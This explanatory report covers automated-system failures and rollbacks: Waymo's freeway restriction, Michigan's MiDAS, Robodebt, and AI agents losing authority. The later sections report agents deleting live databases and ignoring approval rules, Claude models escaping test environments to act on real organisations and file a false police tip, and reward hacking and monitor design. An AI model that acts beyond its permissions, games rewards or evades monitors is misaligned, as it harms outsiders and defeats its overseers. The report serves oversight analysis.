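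The restriction will last until Waymo shows the department that it has taken effective corrective action. Potter reports that Waymo must prove that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. As of 18 November, the DMV had given no timetable, and Waymo had not said how long its national pause would last.

### How a good average can hide a repeated failure

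Waymo's overall safety figures are strong. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. Sataua (2026) compares these figures with the DMV's finding in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars avoided 841 injury-causing crashes. Given the 82% reduction, this implies that its cars had about 185 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 1,025. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, so the figures include those it blames on other drivers.

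These numbers and the finding of an imminent hazard can both be right, because freeway construction zones make up a small part of all driving. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury-causing crashes over some distance, ten of them in freeway construction zones, and that robotaxis are three times as dangerous as people in those zones. These invented figures show what could happen to the total:

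| Setting | Crashes by human drivers | Crashes by robotaxis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway construction zones | 10 | 30 | 200% more |
| All other driving | 990 | 150 | 85% fewer |
| Total | 1,000 | 180 | 82% fewer |

The robotaxis' total is 82% lower, as in Waymo's real figures, but a construction worker would be much safer with human drivers going past. Another 100 million miles on the same mix of roads would make the average more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem.

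Waymo's real figures may be even less informative about freeway safety than this example suggests. In March 2026, Waymo's safety page compared its cars with human crash rates on surface streets, meaning ordinary roads other than freeways. If the September figures use the same benchmark, they do not show whether the cars are safer than people on freeways.

Crash statistics also leave out dangerous events that happen not to cause a crash. Waymo says the November entries on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, so they don't count toward its crash rate. But they put cars where workers on foot expected no traffic, and whether anyone got hurt depended partly on where those workers were standing.

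Of the 16 entries that Waymo and the DMV have described, 15 happened on just three days. One likely reason is that the cars run the same software, so a layout of signs or cones that misleads one car can mislead the next. Human drivers don't all misread a sign in the same way. A fleet with a low average error rate can therefore still send several cars into the same work crew in one night.

### Old miles and new software

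Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies automated vehicles, objects to relying on Waymo's accumulated miles. He told Sataua that the company's software and vehicles change constantly, so the system on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles.

Waymo's published record of 270 million miles runs to the end of June, and the last cars received the June recall's construction-zone update by 29 June. Almost all of those miles were therefore driven without the update, so the record can't show that it worked or that it caused no new problems, such as braking for construction zones that weren't there.

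Miles driven before a software update still provide some evidence about a robotaxi's safety afterward, because an update that changes how a car handles cones presumably leaves much of its other driving alone. Waymo (2026) reported an 82% reduction in injury-causing crashes in both its June and September figures, which suggests that updates had not made ordinary driving noticeably worse. But both figures are cumulative, and the second adds only about 50 million miles to the 220 million in the first, so a recent decline in safety would barely change the percentage.

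The same reasoning limits what the DMV can conclude from old failures. Waymo has since replaced the software involved in the April and May entries, so on their own they would be weak evidence about its cars in November. The entries of 5 November came after the update, which made the department's case much stronger.

### Weighing the restriction

Waymo called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents". In its defense, the company reported the earlier entries, paused service itself and extended the November pause to states that had not asked for one. A restriction can also lead to deaths if it moves passengers into more dangerous cars. If Waymo's cars are as safe on freeways as they appear to be on city streets, passengers who switch to human drivers take on extra risk.

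Nobody outside the company can check how isolated the incidents were. The recall report includes the number of cars that entered construction zones, but not how many others passed such zones correctly or how many miles the fleet drove on freeways. The missing figures, for the current software alone, would be the most relevant to deciding whether to reopen freeways to the fleet.

Without those figures, the DMV knew of a hazard to construction workers and a remedy that had apparently failed, and it had no public evidence that freeway rides were saving lives. Its restriction also disrupted fairly little service, since Waymo continued its surface-street rides, which numbered more than half a million a week, according to Sataua. Suspending the whole permit would have been much harder to justify, because it would have removed the cars from the roads where their safety record is strongest.

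## What happens when automated official decisions do harm that nobody sees at once?

Everyone nearby can see a robotaxi in a closed freeway lane, but a person who receives a letter demanding money back may not know that thousands of others have received one too. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment benefit fraud, often with no human decision. From 2015 to 2019, Australia billed benefit recipients under a scheme known as Robodebt, using a calculation that government lawyers had questioned before the scheme began. Michigan later reversed most of the fraud findings it reviewed, and Australia cancelled every debt based on the calculation.

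### Michigan's fraud findings

Employers in Michigan reported each worker's wages by quarter, and the state's unemployment agency often averaged those wages over every week of the quarter. Someone who worked in January and February, then lost the job and claimed benefits in March, would therefore seem to have been earning in March. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Average wages also cannot show intent, which is required for fraud.

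Bridge Michigan describes MiDAS as designed to work without human oversight. Staff had some part in about a third of the cases that the agency later re-examined. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives results for everyone who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
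|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The reversals total about 44,000, or 70% of the cases. The agency said that 49,910 people were involved and that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In 2022, the state also agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

The better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency's director was still citing that figure years later (Dale (2023)). The 85% figure is more reliable for the computer's decisions because it covers all the ones that nobody appealed.

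A reversal did not always mean that the person owed nothing. The agency said that most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. That is hard to accept for the cases in which staff took part. According to the agency's interim figures, 72% of the reversed findings in those cases rested on averaged wages, which are poor evidence of overpayment.

Those interim figures also show that involving a person did not remove the faulty rule. Investigators probably caught many of the computer's errors, since their cases were reversed much less often, but the agency may have sent them a different mix of cases. Even so, 44% of their cases were reversed, which is a very high error rate for accusations of fraud.

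In August 2015, the agency stopped letting its MiDAS computer system decide fraud cases and had trained staff decide them instead. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) says the station had spent the past year reporting on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. The rollback therefore came within months of the station's first reports, but 22 months after MiDAS began deciding cases. The agency took another two years to finish reviewing those cases.

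### How Robodebt turned a year's pay into a debt

Australian benefit recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and by law their benefit depended on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office held employers' figures, which often covered a whole year. Robodebt compared these with the earnings recipients had reported and sent recipients requests to explain any difference. If they did not, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights, recalculated the benefit and billed them for any apparent overpayment, often with a 10% penalty. The overview chapter of Australia's 2023 Royal Commission, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains the method.

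Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses their job. For the remaining 13 fortnights, they receive A$600 a fortnight in benefits and truthfully report no income. For simplicity, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
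| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual pay | None | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged pay | None claimed | A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,200, and the penalty raises it to A$5,720. The person owes nothing.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that it fails for people with irregular work, particularly students, because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. People who need benefits for part of a year are especially likely to have uneven earnings, so the method was least accurate for many of the people it was applied to.

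### The check that disappeared

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services selected about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department raised a debt only after these checks.

Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews reached back about five years. Officials deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Some letters went to old addresses, and people who never saw them could not reply. Others logged on and confirmed their annual income total because it was correct, not knowing that the system would then average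 it. The debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated.

In September 2016, the department went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. It had planned 866,857 reviews for the first three tax years, which would take 43 weeks at the new pace instead of 43 years at the old one. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

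The department had measured the method's accuracy in 2014, before the scheme began. Just over 95% of the averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure does not measure how large the differences were or how many people owed nothing.

The public argument was about a much lower error rate of 20%. The department said about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt, and critics treated the rest as errors. But the 80% included debts calculated by averaging, so many of the system's mistakes were counted as correct results.

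### Why no single event forced a stop

When Knight Capital's router failed, the firm lost its own money and knew within minutes, whereas Robodebt's errors brought the government money. Senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the savings achieved, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. A false debt that somebody paid improved both measures. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, so stopping the scheme would have left its budget short.

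About 381,000 people eventually received refunds totalling A$746 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. That is a lot of money for someone on benefits, but seldom enough to justify a court case. Because people had to disprove the debt themselves, someone who could not find an old payslip looked the same in the department's records as someone who owed money.

The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them. By July 2017, the minister responsible knew of at least two deaths in which relatives had named the scheme as a factor. The department looked into individual cases but did not examine whether the scheme itself was producing false debts.

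### Five years of warnings

The department had good evidence against averaging long before it stopped:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not comply with the law | Officials removed any mention of averaging from the proposal to Cabinet |
| Mid-2015 | About 60% of people in a pilot did not respond | A draft briefing on the pilot never went to the department's head |
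| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | The scheme expanded that year |
| December 2016 | Recipients, journalists and welfare groups described false debts | Ministers defended the scheme, then changed parts of it |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled averaging unlawful | The department neither appealed nor stopped |
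| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the advice completed |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged data alone could not prove a debt | The government stopped relying on it alone in November |

The withdrawal came nearly five years after the first legal warning and almost three years after the public outcry. The problem was especially clear from the pilot, in which 60% of people did not respond. At that rate, the system would average the income of at least 60% of people, and the department already knew that averaging usually gave the wrong amount.

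The government reduced the system's authority in early 2017. It required a manual step before the system could calculate a debt by averaging, and for about six months it suspended averaging for people who had not completed a review. It also renamed the programme. But it kept the averaging rule and still expected recipients to disprove the result, so the false debts continued.

An outside investigation could have ended the scheme that year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal. The social services department first supplied a new opinion that supported averaging and withheld the contrary advice from 2014. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to meet the concerns it raised. The Ombudsman's report did not address whether averaging was legal, and ministers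 then cited the report as proof that Robodebt was lawful. Like California's regulator in the Cruise case, the Ombudsman depended on evidence held by the organisation under investigation.

### What appeals can reveal

People could challenge a debt at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the use of averaging, and about 114 that accepted it. The tribunal questioned averaging in about 79% of these decisions. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so this is not an estimate of the share of all debts that were wrong.

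The reasons for the decisions mattered more than the percentage, because the tribunal found fault with the method, which the department was using on everyone. An error such as a misread payslip might affect only one file. The department corrected the individual cases and kept using the method. It did not appeal, and in May 2018 an internal recommendation warned that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients could not cite them. In a passage quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, the Federal Court later said that the government could have avoided the hardship by heeding the decisions or appealing them.

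A small number of appeals does not mean that errors were rare, because most people who had a good case never appealed. The 545 tribunal decisions amount to about one for every 700 people who later received refunds. In Michigan, only about 7% of the fraud cases from the automated period went through appeals, yet the state reversed 70% of the rest when it checked them.

An agency that used reversals as a trigger for reducing a system's authority would also need to know its normal reversal rate. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had returned fraud decisions to staff, judges still reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. Some of those decisions may have dated from the automated period, but others may reflect new evidence at hearings, which is common in appeals. An agency could also recheck a random sample of decisions by hand, which would find errors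 even if nobody complained. The department's 2014 comparison was a check of this kind, and its result was clear.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency track tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues, and that the tribunal publish the important ones. Kyrou explains that the law replacing the tribunal requires the new one to publish such decisions and report systemic problems to ministers.

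### Withdrawal and repayment

The government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts on 19 November 2019, while settling a Federal Court case brought by a recipient. In 2020, it agreed to refund or cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. The cancelled debts totalled A$1.751 billion.

An earlier class action settlement of A$112 million did not reflect evidence that the Royal Commission later uncovered. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved a further A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that payments were due before the end of 2026, seven years after the government abandoned the method.

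### Was automation to blame?

Before Robodebt, the department had matched its records with tax data for years, and the law let its officers average income in limited circumstances. They did so rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and with other evidence that the person's pay was regular. Officials defended averaging under Robodebt as something the department had "always" used and as a "last resort", but it produced debts for three quarters of the people the online system dealt with.

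The faulty rule also came before the online system. From July 2015, staff ran the programme manually and used averaging when recipients did not respond, and the department's use of averaging rose sharply. Replacing the software with people who had to follow the same rule would not have made the debts accurate.

Automation made the harm much larger because staff time no longer limited the number of reviews. It also removed people who might have noticed that a debt made no sense. Taylor, the compliance officer, recognised the problem while working on the manual version. A whistleblower later said officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a "key factor in the harm". This is a fair judgement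 about the scale of the harm, but the error itself came from officials who let an estimate replace evidence. A human check would have corrected it only if officers had been free to ask employers for the real figures and reject the average.

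## What authority has already been taken back from AI agents?

Companies and users have taken authority back from AI agents since at least July 2025. Two software firms restricted access to live data or delayed its deletion after agents wiped customers' databases. In 2026 Anthropic paused some tests and training after its Claude models acted on other organisations' systems, and in October it cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. Some US banks have tightened limits on their own agents because of failures elsewhere. Most information about these cases comes from the companies themselves, users who lost data, or journalists' unnamed sources.

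### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose customers make software by describing what they want. The agent could write code and run commands on the application's live database. Lemkin had told it to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the database, which held records on more than a thousand executives. It also told him the data could not be recovered, but he got it back.

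Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Lemkin's ban on changes had been only an instruction to the agent. Separating the databases takes away the agent's access to live data, so it works even if the agent ignores an instruction. The rollback was narrow, because the agent could still write code and alter development data.

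PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, lost its live data in April 2026. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found a credential in an unrelated file. The agent used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The deletion took about nine seconds and also removed the backups kept in the same place. Crane had created the credential to manage web addresses and had not realised it also permitted deletion.

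Railway recovered the data and changed the command so that deletions take effect only after a delay. The agent's deletion was nearly irreversible, but the same action can now be undone during the delay. The delay applies to any person or program that sends the command. An approval step inside the agent would have protected PocketOS only from that agent, and a supervisor watching the screen could hardly have reacted in nine seconds.

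### An email agent told to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works at Meta on making AI systems behave as intended, let an agent called OpenClaw manage her email. She asked it to suggest messages to delete or archive, and to wait for her approval. It started deleting messages anyway and continued while she messaged it from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer it was on to halt it.

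The arrangement had worked on a small test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, so the agent condensed the earlier conversation and lost the instruction to wait. If she is right, more trials on the test inbox would not have exposed the problem, because that inbox was too small to fill the memory.

The agent later wrote that it had saved the approval rule in its notes. This was a weak rollback, since the agent still has to read and follow a saved rule. If it had been allowed to label messages but not delete them, it could have done the job she asked for without relying on its memory.

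### Amazon's disputed approval rule

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, an AI coding tool, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025. Amazon denied that AI was the cause. It blamed access permissions that an employee had set too broadly, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool. It also said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

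The two explanations are compatible, because the AI tool may have caused the damage while acting within permissions that were too broad. In that case, correcting those permissions would be the right response. Amazon says it added an approval step after the interruption, though the step applies to people as well as AI tools.

A second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's online store. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* summarises a Financial Times report on an internal briefing, which described a "trend of incidents" linked partly to changes made with AI. According to the report, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon rejected much of this, saying that only one of the incidents was related to AI, none involved AI-written code, AWS was not involved, and Amazon did not require such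 approval (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*).

The accounts may differ because managers proposed the rule and then did not adopt it. According to Rogelberg, a senior vice-president wrote in an email that a coming meeting would help introduce the sign-off. Without the full email or evidence of what engineers did afterwards, the rule should not count as a confirmed rollback.

### A freeze on training environments

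Anthropic's measures mostly concern models still in development. Companies train agents partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards the results. Each task has an environment that supplies the tools, files and scoring rule. If the rule is flawed, the model may learn to earn rewards without doing the task, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

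In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this in a model called Mythos Preview and discarded three days of its training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company "rolled back" the training, but this was a case of reverting, because the company went back to an earlier copy of the model and changed the training environments.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, staff rebuilt the software that ran the environments and the process for reviewing them, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it.

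During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and recertified before it could be used in another training run. Anthropic could therefore reinstate environments one by one, so a difficult repair to one did not delay the others.

The freeze restricted Anthropic's staff more directly than its agents. It still counts as a rollback because the company withdrew environments where models had been acting and set a new requirement for bringing them back. The flagged environments were already in the production mix, so the earlier checks had either passed them or failed to keep up.

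Anthropic's human reviewers also made the opposite error to automation bias when they dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. As a result, some flawed environments stayed in training longer. The company says it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments to find out what they can do. In simulations, the model tried to get out of its test environment and attack other systems. The company's production models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can make a model dangerous, but it used an unusually high concentration of them. It does not show how much harm the April freeze prevented, and Anthropic only suspects that its quality control averted worse incidents.

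Anthropic also tightened its security that spring. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. But the effort missed the company's model evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

### Evaluations halted on suspicion

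On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to break into a practice target. It soon found records suggesting that Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day.

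Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff identified three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an error in a partner's test environment had left them connected. They were also running without the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its public products.

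Anthropic halted the tests before confirming what had happened, whereas Knight Capital's engineers tried to repair their router while it was still trading. Halting was also less disruptive for Anthropic, because no customer was waiting for a test to finish.

The three incidents involved six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Despite that low rate, Anthropic had reason to do more than repair the environments involved. It had just learned that a test it believed to be closed was open, and it could not know which others had the same fault until it checked them. The harm also fell on organisations that had not agreed to take part.

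The first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Staff had found it in August while collecting records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and had agreed to investigate independently. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as severe.

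Anthropic also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its tests. Axios also reports that Anthropic had previously argued that advancing capabilities did not require an immediate pause, as long as its safety guardrails were followed.

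OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after the Hugging Face incident. According to Fortune (2026), it also introduced monitoring designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. The automatic pause does not depend on someone being willing to stop the model, but a fast agent can do damage well within 30 minutes, as the one at PocketOS did in nine seconds.

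### What Anthropic required before resuming

By 31 August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations and most of the paused training. It set different conditions for different activities:

| Activity | Condition for resuming | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cybersecurity evaluations | A monitor that blocks suspicious actions before they run; a review of recent records; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
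| Partners' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models | A commitment to new rules on isolation, checking and monitoring | Running |
| Higher-risk training environments | A similar monitor, adapted for training; a manual review or an updated monitor for some | Most running, some still paused |

The monitor needed adapting because a model in training learns from whatever raises or lowers its reward. A badly designed monitor could teach the model to avoid detection instead of avoiding the forbidden action.

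Anthropic's partners must now run cybersecurity tests without internet access by default, and confirm before each evaluation that the environment is closed. They must let the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision, and check that the task can be solved, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible. Each prompt must state what the model may and may not touch. A monitor must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model exceeds those limits.

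These conditions would probably have prevented the known incidents. All four depended on an internet connection that should have been closed, and a check beforehand could have found it. In tests, Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the most serious one, because the model repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation and the monitor, like the model, treated this as true.

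Anthropic had less success correcting the models. In a simulated version of one of the incidents, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models showed such behaviour about 30% of the time, though Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts their real behaviour. The case for resuming therefore rested mainly on keeping the models contained and monitored. The repair of the 737 MAX similarly limited what the software could do when its information was wrong.

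Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models, which had written that they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task and were reckless in pursuing it. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. If Anthropic had reopened the tests based only on its July explanation, it might have thought that closing the internet connection was enough. Its August conditions were safer because they added a monitor that could stop a model if the first barrier failed.

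### Cutting internet access in October

After the July incidents, Anthropic kept looking for less serious cases in other kinds of tests, including some where it had deliberately given Claude internet access. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways Anthropic had not intended. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal.

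Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website for the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that this happened on 18 July, during a test in which the model made up tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that authorities criticised the company for the delay.

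Anthropic had already disconnected some of its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations from the internet, and then extended the restriction to all internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) quotes the condition for lifting it, which is confirmation that the company's security and monitoring can really stop this behaviour. Lifting the restriction therefore depends on a demonstrated result rather than a date, but Anthropic decides whether the condition has been met.

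*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its new monitoring blocked every case the company described. That is encouraging, though a monitor can block all the known cases and still miss new ones. Rijo also points out that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents occurred, how many records it reviewed or what share of runs was affected. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether the behaviour was common or how demanding the test of the monitor was.

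The October restriction removes internet access from harmless evaluations as well as risky ones, which makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Anthropic had given Claude internet access in some of them to measure how well it performs real-world tasks, and a model that behaves well on a closed copy of the web may act differently on the real one. The announced restriction applied only to evaluations, and in October the company was still searching the records of training environments in which Claude had internet access.

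A narrower rule that let Claude read web pages but not submit forms would have stopped the false tip, but not every case of Claude getting around a restriction to reach data. Closing the connection is easier to enforce until Anthropic knows that its monitor can distinguish acceptable actions from unacceptable ones.

### Banks act before an accident

In *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls…* (November 2026), Reuters reported that several large and mid-sized US banks were restricting their own agents in response to the OpenAI incidents. Four unnamed sources said a number of banks were limiting what agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two of the sources described banks tightening limits on agents' credentials and activities and keeping test systems separate from daily banking.

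One source added that banks were limiting how long agents could keep working and preparing backup plans in case they had to shut one down. Knight had no such fallback when its router failed. Reuters does not report how many banks have taken each step, how long an agent may run, or whether any bank has rehearsed a shutdown.

A time limit helps against some failures. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so an eight-hour limit would have cut them all short, although a model might already have done harm by then. A time limit would have made no difference at PocketOS, where a limit on credentials would have protected the data.

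Some of these measures may restrict agents that banks had not yet deployed, in which case no agent lost authority it already had. One source said the Hugging Face incident had discouraged banks from adopting the latest models. With this caution, banks may forgo useful work by agents that would have caused no trouble. But the banks are asking whether a failure in one system could happen in another, which Knight failed to do after its smaller loss in 2011.

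### Who noticed, and how late

The delay before anyone noticed a failure depended largely on who suffered the damage:

| Case | Who noticed | Delay | Scope of the rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user who lost data | Short | Narrow: live database |
| PocketOS | The customer that lost data | Short | Narrow: immediate deletion |
| Email agent | The user | None, she watched it happen | One session halted |
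| Anthropic, first three incidents | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest | Broad: all cybersecurity evaluations, higher-risk training |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | Anthropic, while preparing records for METR | About seven months | Found during the existing restrictions |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Police learned after 81 days | Broad: internet access in all internal evaluations |

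Lemkin, Crane and Yue each lost something of their own and knew which agent had caused the loss, but Anthropic's models affected outsiders who had no reason to suspect an AI test. Anthropic was able to reach two of the organisations involved in the first three incidents, and neither had detected anything. Complaints would therefore have been a poor way to find these failures, as they were with Robodebt. Anthropic found them by searching the detailed records it had kept, but it began searching only after a competitor's disclosure.

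The narrow rollbacks followed failures with an obvious immediate cause, such as an agent that could reach a live database. Anthropic made its broad rollbacks when it did not yet know how far a problem extended. It then restored most of the cybersecurity and training work within weeks because it could attach separate conditions to each part.

The false police tip, which the Philadelphia police found in their own records, has the strongest outside confirmation. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, in which it had deliberately given the model internet access. But Axios' report on the training pauses relies on Anthropic's post and a company statement. Anthropic's account is more credible because it published embarrassing findings, but the company chose which figures to release. Its agreement with METR gives METR's investigators access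 to employees and to records beyond the period of the incidents, so they can check claims that the public cannot.

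## How much trouble-free work justifies giving an AI agent more authority?

Anthropic checked 141,006 cybersecurity test runs and found that six had reached real organisations' systems. Someone who read 1,000 of those runs, picked at random, would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six. A clean record is evidence only against failures common enough that they would probably have shown up in it. It takes about 30,000 clean runs to support the claim that an agent takes a destructive action less than once in 10,000 runs, and those runs must be independent and resemble the agent's future work.

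### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that an agent does something destructive in one run. If the runs are independent and p stays the same, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np ≈ 3 and:

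p ≈ 3/n

If an agent completes n runs without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" here means a record this clean would occur at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above that limit. It does not mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe.

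Supporting a failure rate below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs with no failures, because 3/n must equal 1/10,000. If one failure occurs, the calculation uses the chance of seeing at most one failure, so n times the failure rate must reach about 4.74 instead of 3, and the test needs about 47,000 runs. With two failures, it needs about 63,000.

A team has to choose the number of runs beforehand. If it plans 30,000, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,000, it gives the agent a second chance to pass. Allowing that extension raises the chance that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 passes from 5% to about 7.6%. If the team repairs the agent after the failure, it is testing a changed system, and the earlier runs may no longer count.

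Good agents often fail this test. An agent with a true failure rate of one in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, still has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs. Accepting lower confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), on testing AI control systems, calculates that about 45 trials without a failure support a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, whereas 95% confidence would take 59.

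### What a failure costs

At one failure in 10,000 runs, a failure that costs $100 adds an average of one cent to each run, and one that costs $1 million adds $100. An agent that does 1,000 runs a day would lose about $10 a day in the first case and $100,000 in the second. A company willing to lose an average of $1 a run would need very different records:

| Cost of one failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean runs needed |
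|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |

The number of clean runs an agent needs grows in proportion to the damage it could do, so limiting that damage can replace a lot of testing. If a company restricts its invoice agent so that the worst error costs $10,000 instead of $1 million, the agent needs 30,000 clean runs instead of 3 million. The limit has to cover total spending as well as each payment.

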